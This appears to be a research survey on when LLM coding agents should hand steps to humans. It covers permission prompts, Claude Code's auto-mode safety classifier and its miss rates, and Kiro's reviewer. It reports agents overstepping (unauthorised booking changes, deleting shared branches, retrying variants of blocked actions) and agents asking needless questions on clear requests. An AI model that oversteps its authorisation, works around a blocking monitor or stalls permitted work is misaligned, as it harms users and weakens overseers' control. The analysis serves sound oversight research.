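# Learned and heuristic policies for deciding when an LLM coding agent should hand a step to a human

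## The decision to hand a step to a human, and ways of making it

A coding agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) works through a software task step by step, reading and changing files, running commands, and using the results to choose what to do next. The agent can go on by itself at most steps, but at some it would do better to stop and let a person answer a question, approve a command or do part of the work. Such a stop is a *handoff*, and whatever decides whether to stop is a *handoff policy*. The policy may be a line in a settings file, an instruction to the model in ordinary English, or a second model trained on records of earlier runs.

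Policies can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is an interruption on a step the agent would have handled well alone. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), for example, the models asked a question on 82–93% of unambiguous requests, so a person had to repeat what the context already contained. A *missed handoff* is a step the agent handled alone although human help would have improved the outcome. A policy can avoid all false alarms by never stopping, or all missed handoffs by always stopping, so comparisons are most useful between policies that interrupt about equally often.

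### How a coding agent works

The language model only takes in text and produces text. The rest of the agent is the *harness*, the program that sends the model its input and carries out the actions it requests. Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built a deliberately small agent, Ark, whose central loop takes 18 lines of code. On each pass, the harness sends the model a system prompt (standing instructions), the task, and a record of everything done so far. The model replies with one of five actions: list the files in a folder, read a file, search for text, run the tests, or finish and return a set of edits. The harness executes the action, adds the output to the record, and repeats the loop until the model selects the finish action or the loop reaches its limit.

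The complete record of the task, actions and results in a run is called a *trajectory*. The model keeps nothing in memory between calls, so the trajectory is its only information about the run. Most handoff policies also rely on the trajectory.

Either the model or the harness can decide to hand a step to a human. The model does this by requesting to ask the user a question, just as it would request a file. The harness does it after receiving the model's request and before executing it. *Agentic Much?* (2026) describes harnesses that ask the user at this point to confirm an edit or a shell command. Harnesses also change faster than models do. As *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out, a harness update can change which tools are available or when the loop ends while the model stays the same, so a policy fitted to last month's trajectories may face a rather different agent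 today.

### SWE-bench and the resolved rate

Most experiments on coding agents use tasks from SWE-bench or its descendants. Each original SWE-bench task starts from an issue (a bug report or request) that developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects have already dealt with. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the agent's edits are then tested with two sets of tests that the agent never sees. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the fix, so they catch damage to the rest of the code. A task counts as resolved only if both sets pass, and the *resolved rate* is the share of tasks resolved. For the Verified edition, OpenAI had software developers screen 1,699 tasks and kept 500.

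Hidden tests are an objective measure, but some require behavior that the issue never mentions, which matters a good deal for handoffs. For example, one issue in Verified asks that a date-selection widget in the web framework Django stop crashing when someone submits an enormous year. The hidden test requires the widget to return the exact string "0-0-0", which isn't in the issue. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two LLM judges to look for such tests and flagged 23% of Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a newer collection. The top 30 submissions on Verified resolve 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. When Aggarwal and Hu loosened the flagged tests, 61% of 2,186 previously failing solutions passed.

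When an agent may ask questions during such a task, experimenters seldom hire people to answer them over hundreds of runs. They often use a *simulated human* instead, which is a language model or lookup table that answers in a person's place. If the simulated human has access to the original fix, it can supply "0-0-0", which raises the resolved rate. A real user who only wanted the crash to stop might have had no opinion. Some of the measured benefit of asking can therefore come from learning what the test requires, which is of no use outside the benchmark.

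Memorised solutions have the opposite effect, because a model that has memorised the answer doesn't need to ask for it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that, for some tasks, every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the issue. The company stopped publishing Verified scores.

### Four kinds of handoff

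The human can do four rather different things when the agent stops:

- take over the step, after which the agent carries on from the result;
- answer a question about a missing fact or a preference;
- approve or refuse a specific action before it runs;
- correct finished work, by editing it or sending it back with comments.

*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for people and agents working together, uses slightly different categories: clarification, feedback and control. Its "control" covers both approval and takeover. We separate the two here because approval takes a glance and a takeover can take an afternoon, so assigning the same amount of human time to every handoff would hide the difference.

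A test case from Wu and colleagues shows how asking a question and seeking approval serve different purposes. A customer wants to move a booking to the cheapest economy flights on the following day. Working alone, the agent kept the original business cabin and changed the booking without authorisation. With the human as an equal partner, the agent asked about the cabin and flights, then sought permission before making the change, and succeeded. Across six domains, agents in this equal arrangement completed up to 65.4% of the tasks they had failed alone. Giving the human still more of the work brought smaller gains and sometimes losses.

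In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model can question the user at any point in a run by calling a tool named AskUserQuestion. According to Anthropic's documentation, each call contains one to four questions with two to four suggested answers each, and the run pauses until the user answers, however long that takes. Developers can also let users type their own answers. Subagents, which the main agent launches for parts of a job, do not have the tool, so they cannot ask the user directly about an ambiguity.

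Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) recounts that the tool was the developers' third attempt at having the model ask questions. They first attached questions to the plan the model submits for approval, which confused the model because an answer might contradict the plan. They next told the model to write its questions in a fixed text format, but it kept adding sentences or dropping options. A separate tool gave them reliably structured questions, but it does not determine when the model should ask them.

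### When a handoff is worth its cost

Let $h$ be the trajectory so far. Write $V_A(h)$ for the expected outcome of the whole task if the agent takes the next step itself, and $V_H(h)$ for the expected outcome if a human handles that step. The agent should hand over when

$$V_H(h) - V_A(h) > \lambda$$

where $\lambda$, the *intervention cost*, is what one handoff takes off the result, in the same units as the outcome. Both values run to the end of the task and assume that the same policy makes all later decisions.

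An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from asking when in doubt. A user writes, "Show when each customer was last active." The agent has to find the right page in the code, decide whether "active" refers to the last login or the last purchase, edit the code, and run a command (a database migration) that adds a column to the live customer table. The outcome is worth 100 if the page shows the date the user meant, 0 if it does not, and −400 if the migration damages the table.

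The agent has a 90% chance of finding the right page on the first try, and a mistake there does no harm because the agent will notice it on opening the file. Its interpretation has a 70% chance of being right, and no test will reveal a wrong one. Its first edit has only a 50% chance of working, but the project's tests catch most errors, and after repairs the edit works 96% of the time. The migration has a 98% chance of being safe. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the human always gets a step right.

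Without a handoff, the agent's expected value is $0.98 \times 0.70 \times 0.96 \times 100 - 0.02 \times 400 = 57.9$. The table shows the result of adding one handoff at a single stage, before subtracting the handoff's cost.

| Stage | Chance that the agent's next step is right | Expected outcome with one handoff here | Gain | Worth it at λ = 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the request | 90% | 57.9 | 0 | No |
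| Choosing an interpretation | 70% | 86.1 | 28.2 | Yes |
| Editing | 50% | 60.6 | 2.7 | No |
| Running the migration | 98% | 67.2 | 9.3 | Yes |

The edit is a poor place to stop, even though it is the step the agent is least sure of. Calling the human only there leaves 60.6 − 5 = 55.6, which is worse than never calling. The migration merits an interruption despite the agent's near certainty, because a mistake there, though rare, would do so much damage. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) gives the same two grounds for involving a person, neither of which is the same as low confidence in the next step: an action with high or irreversible consequences, and an ambiguity that could send the work down the wrong path.

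The stages also affect one another. Once the user has answered the question about interpretation, the gain from checking the migration rises from 9.3 to 9.9, because there is more good work to lose. With both handoffs, the expected outcome is 96, or 86 after subtracting the value of the user's time. At λ = 10, the migration check would no longer be worthwhile, leaving only the question. The trajectory doesn't determine λ, the value of a minute of the user's attention, so someone has to choose it. It should probably rise with the number of interruptions, since reviewers who face too many approval requests review them less well.

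### Why many steps are harder than one

The rule has a long history in classification, where a model makes a single decision about each input. Chow's *reject option*, from his 1957 and 1970 work on pattern recognition, lets a classifier decline to answer. If a wrong label has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of $d$, the classifier should decline whenever the probability of its best label is below $1 - d$, so for a fixed $d$ the decision depends only on the classifier's confidence.

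*Learning to defer* also considers the person who takes the cases the model declines. Training can account for whether that person is strong where the model is weak, or weak in the same places. Madras and colleagues (2018) trained one function to predict and a separate one to reject, while Mozannar and Sontag (2020) trained a joint predictor for the labels and the deferral. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) covers several experts who charge different fees and arrives at much the same rule as above, that consulting an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds that expert's fee.

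The earlier methods treat each decision as independent, but in a task with many steps, one decision affects the next. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, objected that these methods consider only the immediate prediction, whereas a treatment chosen today changes the patient's condition next month. Their method compares deferring now with deferring one step later, and allows for further deferrals in both cases. It defers now when the probability that doing so is better by more than a cost $c$ exceeds a safety threshold. They suggest that domain experts set $c$, with a lower value for critical care than for chronic illness.

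A coding agent's run can become unrecoverable before it visibly fails. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) cites an analysis of 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Half of the runs had made their decisive error by step 7 and could no longer be saved by around step 12, but the first visible failure came only around step 16. In a typical failing run, a policy that waits for a visible failure would therefore call the human about four steps after the run could no longer be saved.

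The other difficulty is that the decision rule needs the difference between the outcomes of handing over and continuing, but each run gives only one of them. The log does not show whether the agent would have managed alone when it hands over at step 7 and the task succeeds, or whether a person would have prevented the failure when it goes on and fails. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (2023) treats the model's score on a deferred case as a counterfactual for the same reason. In classification, a researcher with access to the model can often get the missing result afterwards by running the model on the deferred input, but in a coding task they would have to run the whole remainder of the job.

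In a laboratory, researchers can to some extent compare handing a step to a human with letting the agent continue. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) notes that a coding agent can restart from the same point in a fresh copy of its workspace, because the model carries nothing over between runs. A researcher could therefore branch a run at step 7 and try both options several times. However, the number of runs needed grows quickly, and a person who has already seen the problem cannot approach it fresh again. Zhao and colleagues work from logs instead, and state that their training labels are hindsight judgements, not measured differences between the options.

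### Rules, prompts and training

The simplest handoff policy is a *fixed trigger*, a hand-written rule such as "ask before every shell command" or "ask after three failed tests". It needs no data, and anyone can read it and predict what it will do. However, its designer must know in advance which steps are likely to cause problems. In the example above, a rule about migrations would have been easy to write, but it would have been hard to write one that catches the double meaning of "active".

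A *prompted policy* leaves that judgement to a language model, which receives an instruction such as "ask if the request is unclear" and no training for the decision. This approach depends on someone finding wording that works and on the model acting on its own estimate of whether the request is ambiguous. *Human Interventions as Labels* reports that a model's decision to ask can differ from that estimate. *Large Language Model-based Human-Agent Collaboration for Complex Task Solving* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that both rules and prompts depend on the particular application and on an experienced designer, and that a poor design choice lowers performance. The paper uses this argument to justify training a policy, so the claim needs to be tested against results.

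*Learned policies* take their rules or parameters from data about past runs. In the simplest methods, an algorithm searches the records for readable conditions that tend to precede failure, and a person can inspect or remove each one. In the most complex, training adjusts the parameters of a neural network, often a language model, that reads the trajectory and returns a decision. Both need many trajectories, and either labels for the steps at which a human should have intervened or a reward that scores the finished run. Learned policies thus replace knowledge about the task with knowledge about how to label or score it, which may or may not be easier to obtain.

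*Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works and found that only nine learn their intervention policy. Six use rules or thresholds, and the other 35 fix a single form of intervention by design. The review covers work on robots, medical advice and group discussions, so these counts are weak evidence about coding agents. Moghaddam and Alipour judge rules to be easy to inspect but brittle when conditions change. They think learned policies adapt better to individuals but raise questions of assurance that almost none of the 50 works addresses.

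*Supervised fine-tuning* is one of two training methods that recur in this field. It gradually adjusts an existing model's parameters to make the right output for each training input more probable. For a handoff policy, the input is a trajectory up to some step and the output is a decision such as "allow" or "pause". The policy also learns to repeat mistakes in the labels, whether people or programs supplied them.

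*Reinforcement learning* does not need a correct answer for each step. The policy makes its decisions, a reward scores the run, and training makes the decisions that led to high rewards more probable. The reward can penalize interruptions directly, as it does for Feng and colleagues, who subtract λ for every human intervention. The method tends to need many runs, because one score at the end of a thirty-step run gives very little information about which decisions led to it.

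Running many trials with a live person in each would be slow and expensive, so researchers often train *offline*, using only stored trajectories. Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of labels is already offline. In reinforcement learning, offline training creates a mismatch because the stored decisions came from a different policy. Feng and colleagues correct for this by weighting each stored decision by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and they cap the weight so that a few unusual cases cannot dominate. The correction cannot help where the old policy never called a human, because there are no stored handoffs to reweight.

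## Permission prompts in coding tools: fixed rules and the classifier that replaced them

Most developers first encounter a handoff as a permission prompt. The agent requests a shell command, and the harness holds it until the user allows or refuses it. For years, fixed rules decided when the prompt appeared. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code originally asked by default before every file write and shell command. Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, also asked before many actions unless the user had approved the tool in advance. In 2026 both companies began letting a language model make most of these decisions, and the figures they published show how people respond to fixed rules in everyday use.

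### The fixed trigger and its exceptions

Claude Code keeps the old default as Manual mode. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent can read files in its working folder freely in this mode, but it must ask before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Another mode also allows edits and simple file operations, such as creating a folder. The loosest mode, bypassPermissions, allows almost everything and suits only isolated machines. Users can also add their own rules: an allow rule lets a matching command run without a prompt, an ask rule always causes a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the command in every mode.

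These rules are limited because they match the text of a command. Anthropic's configuration guide warns that a rule requiring a prompt before commands that begin with `git push` misses the same push written as `git -C <dir> push`. Allow rules tend to permit too much, since a rule that permits any command beginning with `python` permits whatever a Python script can do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. It puts rules that allow any shell command at 5%, and rules for Python or a similar interpreter, which permit nearly as much, at another 43%. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions.

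The policy *Ask before every command* was therefore less strict in practice than as written. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105 of 290 user reports. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

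Users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see in Claude Code. Most of these prompts are probably false alarms, since most of the commands an agent requests are harmless. But the approval rate doesn't measure how often users read a command before approving it. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They concluded that tools should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. The same caution applies to training a handoff policy on permission logs, because a policy that approved everything would match the user's decision 97% of the time without learning which commands are dangerous.

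### How auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with a second language model, the *classifier*, which reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process, and the configuration guide adds the details of user-written rules. Each action the agent requests goes through these checks in order:

1. The harness applies the user's deny and ask rules. A match blocks the action or prompts the user, and the classifier has no say.
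2. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do commands that match a narrow allow rule, for example one for running the tests. Auto mode suspends the broad rules for interpreters, which would otherwise let the riskiest commands skip review.
3. Edits to files inside the project go ahead, because the user can inspect and undo them through version control.
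4. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and the launching of subagents.

The classifier works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons step by step over the same input before deciding; otherwise the action runs. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage cut that to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate with both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

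The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's file of standing instructions. The harness removes the agent's explanations because they might bias the classifier toward a bad decision, and command output because it might contain planted instructions. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier missed more overreach when it saw both. Removing the user's messages as well reduced misses further, but the classifier then blocked actions the user had clearly asked for.

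Because of this restricted view, if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. The checker in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also reads shortened command output and can run read-only queries, according to *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026). The same paper describes a two-stage checker in Qwen Code that reads the same information as Claude Code's.

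The classifier's decision criteria are written in ordinary English. A fixed template explains how to work out what a command really does and what the user has authorised, and more than twenty default rules block actions such as destroying data, sending internal data outside, switching off logging and deploying to production. A written exception or an explicit request from the user overrides a soft denial, but nothing overrides a hard denial. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force push, which overwrites the shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as authorisation.

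### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the harness returns the refusal and a reason to the agent, usually without involving the user. The agent then looks for a safer route or asks the user for approval. Claude Code automatically returns to manual prompts only after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. If the agent is running with no user present, the process ends instead. According to Claude Almanac, a third-party guide, any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, and users cannot change either threshold.

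False alarms alone would seldom set off this counter. At a rate of 0.4%, twenty mistaken blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions, and three in a row would almost never happen if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, since an agent that is mistakenly blocked is likely to try something similar next. Even so, three blocks in a row should usually mean that the agent keeps attempting variants of a forbidden action. Anthropic publishes no comparison with other thresholds, so it is unknown whether three works better than two or five.

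Auto mode thus combines model judgement, written criteria and fixed triggers. The classifier either allows an action or blocks it. The ask rules, the counter or the agent itself can trigger a call to the human.

On the published evidence, the classifier is a prompted policy surrounded by fixed triggers. Anthropic's engineering account describes a general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a fixed prompt, and the adjustments it reports are changes to the prompt's wording and to the information the classifier receives. The account neither describes nor rules out training on permission decisions. For stops that the agent initiates itself, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) states that the company trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, but gives no method.

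### People and the classifier on the same commands

Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic compared it with human review. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

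The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column shows that testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. Adding human review as a second check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

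Testers also got worse as sessions went on, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the late group may contain more people who click quickly. Fatigue within the session can explain only part of the failure, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five in six dangerous commands.

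The result probably doesn't carry over directly to developers at work. The testers had nothing to lose if the command ran, whereas a developer may look harder at a command aimed at their own machine. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure either side's false alarm rate. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on the announcement, independent software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that confirmation fatigue is real and that frequent prompts won't produce safe behaviour, but noted that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through.

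Even when the agent stops at the right step, the value of the handoff depends on how closely the user reviews it. The 9.3-point gain from handing off the database migration in the example above assumed that the human always got the step right. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful migrations adds about 1.3 points, and one who catches 5% adds about 0.5. At λ = 5, the prompt is worth showing only if the user would catch more than about 54% of harmful migrations.

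Anthropic's second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, limited to accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database, without an explicit request from the user, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

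Because of how Anthropic selected the sessions, these aren't rates of harm in ordinary use, and even the ratio between them is hard to interpret. Suppose, for illustration, that each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of them harmful, and that the pipeline flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones. The harmful shares of flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how often the pipeline flags sessions in each mode. Users also choose their mode, and Anthropic's documentation recommends Manual mode for sensitive work, where a mistake is likely to do more damage.

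The experiment with testers is the stronger evidence of the two because both sides faced the same commands. It supports replacing habitual clicking with a classifier, but it provides much less evidence about careful review. Anthropic still advises users to check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An ask rule can force that check while leaving auto mode on for everything else.

### Plans and single commands

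Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval before starting work, but only 3% of individual permission requests. In a session with one plan and fifty permission requests, they would reject an average of 0.39 plans and 1.5 requests. The requests produce more rejections in total, but each plan is 13 times as likely as a request to change what the agent does next.

One likely reason is that a plan is easier for the user to judge than a command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that plans and edit previews carry the most information of any approval request, while single-line raw commands, the most common kind, carry the least. A user who knows what the software should do can tell when a plan would not achieve that. To judge a command, the same user may have to work out which files it affects and whether anything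 else depends on them.

Rejection may also mean different things at the two stages. Salerno and colleagues separate refusing one action from refusing an entire approach. A user who rejects a plan may only want to change one step, which takes one message to request, while a user who refuses a command in the middle of a task may have to explain what the agent should do instead. Rejecting a plan also wastes no work, because the agent has not started the task, and people who ask for a plan may already intend to revise it.

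None of this shows that approving plans improves the finished software. A rejection rate measures how often people object, not how their objections affect the outcome. Some of the rejected plans would have worked. Some of the rare refusals of a command may each have prevented the loss of a database, which would make a stage with 3% rejections more valuable than one with 39%. Measuring the benefit would require randomly assigning some tasks to plan review and comparing their results with the rest, and Anthropic reports no such experiment.

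The figures do support the narrower conclusion that users engage with plans but mostly not with single commands. It therefore makes sense to ask about the goal and approach in the plan, which users already read, especially since tests often can't reveal that the agent misread the goal. But plan review can't replace checks on commands, because a reasonable plan can lead to a dangerous command that didn't exist when the user made the request. In one incident Anthropic recorded, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a delete command.

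People could also pay less attention to plans if every task began with one. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests (proposed code changes) from agents. Pull requests give reviewers far more information than a one-line prompt, but approval rates still rose by 14.5 percentage points as reviewers gained experience, and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The size of the pull requests didn't change, and approval of human-written ones fell in the same repositories over the same period.

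### Kiro's reviewer and the option to ask

In *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, Giri and Raina (2026) report similar habits among Kiro's users. In one week of internal data from the command-line version, 15.8% of tool calls led to a permission prompt, and users approved 97.1% of these prompts. In 13.4% of sessions, the user had switched approvals off from the start.

Kiro's "Approve for me", released in November 2026 as an optional setting, also applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules first and sends whatever they don't cover to a language model. The model has three possible answers, where Claude Code's classifier has two. It runs an action it finds safe, blocks one it finds unsafe, and asks the user when it can't decide. The third answer is the reject option from classification, with the user deciding the cases that the model declines. Kiro has a counter too, and returns to asking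 the user after three consecutive steps with a blocked action.

During a one-week internal trial, rules settled around 70% of actions and the model reviewed the other 30%. It handled roughly 97% of those without involving the user, passed about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. The model therefore interrupted the user on about 0.6% of all actions, compared with 15.8% earlier. The two samples may differ in their users and tasks, and the 0.6% leaves out prompts from the users' own ask rules. Giri and Raina don't report how many dangerous actions the model approved, so the rate of missed handoffs can't be estimated from their data.

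Asking only when unsure assumes that people will examine a few selected prompts more carefully than a stream of routine ones. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. In its experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. One group had to decide on every action. A second group decided only on 10 actions chosen by a model, including all seven that overstepped. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

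The model flagged every overreaching action, but the people it asked approved 46% of them. People who were asked about every action approved 40%. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 therefore saved effort without any sign of better decisions. The group that set its own rules did worst. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw. A session of about 11 minutes can't reproduce the fatigue of a working day, and a lounge pass is a less serious mistake than a deleted database. Still, the experiment shows that stopping at the right moments can bring little benefit if the person then approves the overreaching action.

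The people who had to review every action still blocked 60% of the overreach, more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the wording of Yan's prompts may have helped as much as their small number. They stated in plain language what the action would do, including the amounts and recipients.

### How often agents stop and users interrupt

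The harness issues permission prompts, but the agent can also stop on its own, and the user can interrupt at any time. Anthropic's February 2026 study measured both agent stops and user interruptions in Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. It counted *turns*, each running from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. New users, with around 10 sessions behind them, interrupted 5% of turns, while experienced users interrupted about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent run without any approvals more often, in over 40% of sessions among those with 750 sessions, compared with about 20% among newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the run and stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would by itself raise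 interruptions.

Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, and to clarify a vague request in 13%. Only 11% of its stops were to seek approval for an action, the sole purpose of a permission prompt. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Some of those interruptions may have been missed handoffs, where the agent could have got the same information sooner by asking.

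These categories come from Claude's own reading of the sessions, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The counts measure how often the agent hands a step to a human, but not whether a given question was worth asking. Judging that requires a measure of the outcome, which the work on trained clarifying questions tries to supply.

Developers' own accounts are consistent with the contrast between plans and commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. The main reasons respondents gave for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they had requested (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. Asked when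 the agent should check in, 65% chose before changes to critical code and 57% chose when instructions were ambiguous. Respondents tended to want check-ins for the kinds of problems that had made them intervene. For example, 63% of those who had intervened over excessive time or cost wanted a check-in when the agent exceeded expectations on either, compared with 20% of the rest.

Users may want a prompt for an action and still approve it without close review. Among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else. The share was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among those who didn't. Respondents who granted more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the remaining requests. The data are self-reported,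 and the researchers cut the sample from 583 submissions to 203, mostly by removing implausibly fast ones, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

The survey also suggests that no single threshold will suit every user. Respondents rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from planning to testing. Differences between people explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. A rule such as "ask more during planning than during testing" would capture little of this variation. If the ratings reflect how much each person minds an interruption, λ depends more on the user than on the type of work, and a policy tuned on one group of developers may interrupt another group too often or too rarely.

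## Triggers that watch for a failing run: hand-made detectors and rules learned from data

A permission prompt covers one action at a time, so it can't catch an agent that has tried the same harmless fix five times. Other triggers monitor the whole run and request human help when the agent repeats itself, tests keep failing, or the reasoning text starts to sound frustrated. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has an *agent stuck detector* that is on by default. It can halt a run after the same action has produced the same result four times or an error three times, or after the agent has alternated between two actions for six cycles.

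Counts like these take little compute, but an agent stuck in a loop doesn't necessarily need a person's help. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that sends automatic corrections to misbehaving coding agents. In a hand-coded sample, infinite loops were the most common problem among the runs that recovered (39%). Among the runs that didn't recover, the most common reason for the failure was that the agent disregarded the correction (37%). It would therefore make sense to try an automatic correction first and call a person only if the agent ignores it.

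Errors can also set off false alarms. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), researchers made the agent's tools fail for two calls and then work again. Ten of 816 runs, all with one of two models, escalated anyway after first hitting the fault in the file editor. Another 14 runs with those models also hit the fault there but carried on, and all produced a patch. Ten of these used only the command line after the fault.

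### A frustration score that could only rise

A more ambitious detector is meant to estimate how badly the run is going overall. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026) uses a program that simulates 18 emotions, including frustration and confusion. Eight fixed rules translate each of the agent's actions into changes in these emotions, as if the agent were a human developer. The frustration score is a running summary of errors and repeated attempts, and doesn't imply that the agent feels anything.

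Modgil tested four families of triggers, all with thresholds set in advance and never tuned:

| Family | What it reads | Example of when it fires |
|---|---|---|
| State threshold | Simulated emotions | Frustration reaches 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| State and actions | Simulated emotions and recent actions | The agent makes the same call three times in five actions, with at least two errors |
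| Wording | The agent's reasoning text | The text suggests going in circles and admits it, and there are errors |
| Model as judge | The action and earlier reasoning | A language model decides that the action meets the written criteria for stepping in |

Three people reviewed a run in which Claude took 56 actions to fix a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, and marked where they would have stepped in. They used the same written criteria as the model judges. For each action, they could ask the agent to pause, reflect on alternatives or clarify what was confusing it. The agent struggled midway but fixed the bug by itself, so no intervention was strictly necessary.

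All four families matched the human marks poorly. The smallest model judge, gpt-5.4-mini, never fired. Larger models fired on up to 32% of actions, but in the settings where they hit any marked action, their F1 scores against one annotator's marks were only 0.09–0.22. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when most firings hit a mark and most marks get a firing. The scores were also unstable because there were so few marks. One judge's score fell from 0.55 to 0.22 when Modgil repeated the same configuration.

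The state thresholds failed more systematically. On five runs of 28 to 59 actions, frustration crossed 0.7 between the 12th and 21st action and stayed above it to the end. The three threshold triggers therefore fired on 39–83% of all actions. Modgil called this the *saturation trap*. Raising the threshold would only have made the constant firing start later.

Modgil first attributed the saturation to the agents, which seemed to accumulate frustration without recovering. A later correction withdrew that explanation. The simulated emotions were supposed to fade with time, but the replay program set the elapsed time between actions to zero. None of the eight rules could lower frustration either. The agents used language suggesting recovery on 21 of 218 steps, but this could not affect the score. The reported firing rates are still correct, but they come from a frustration score that could not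 fall.

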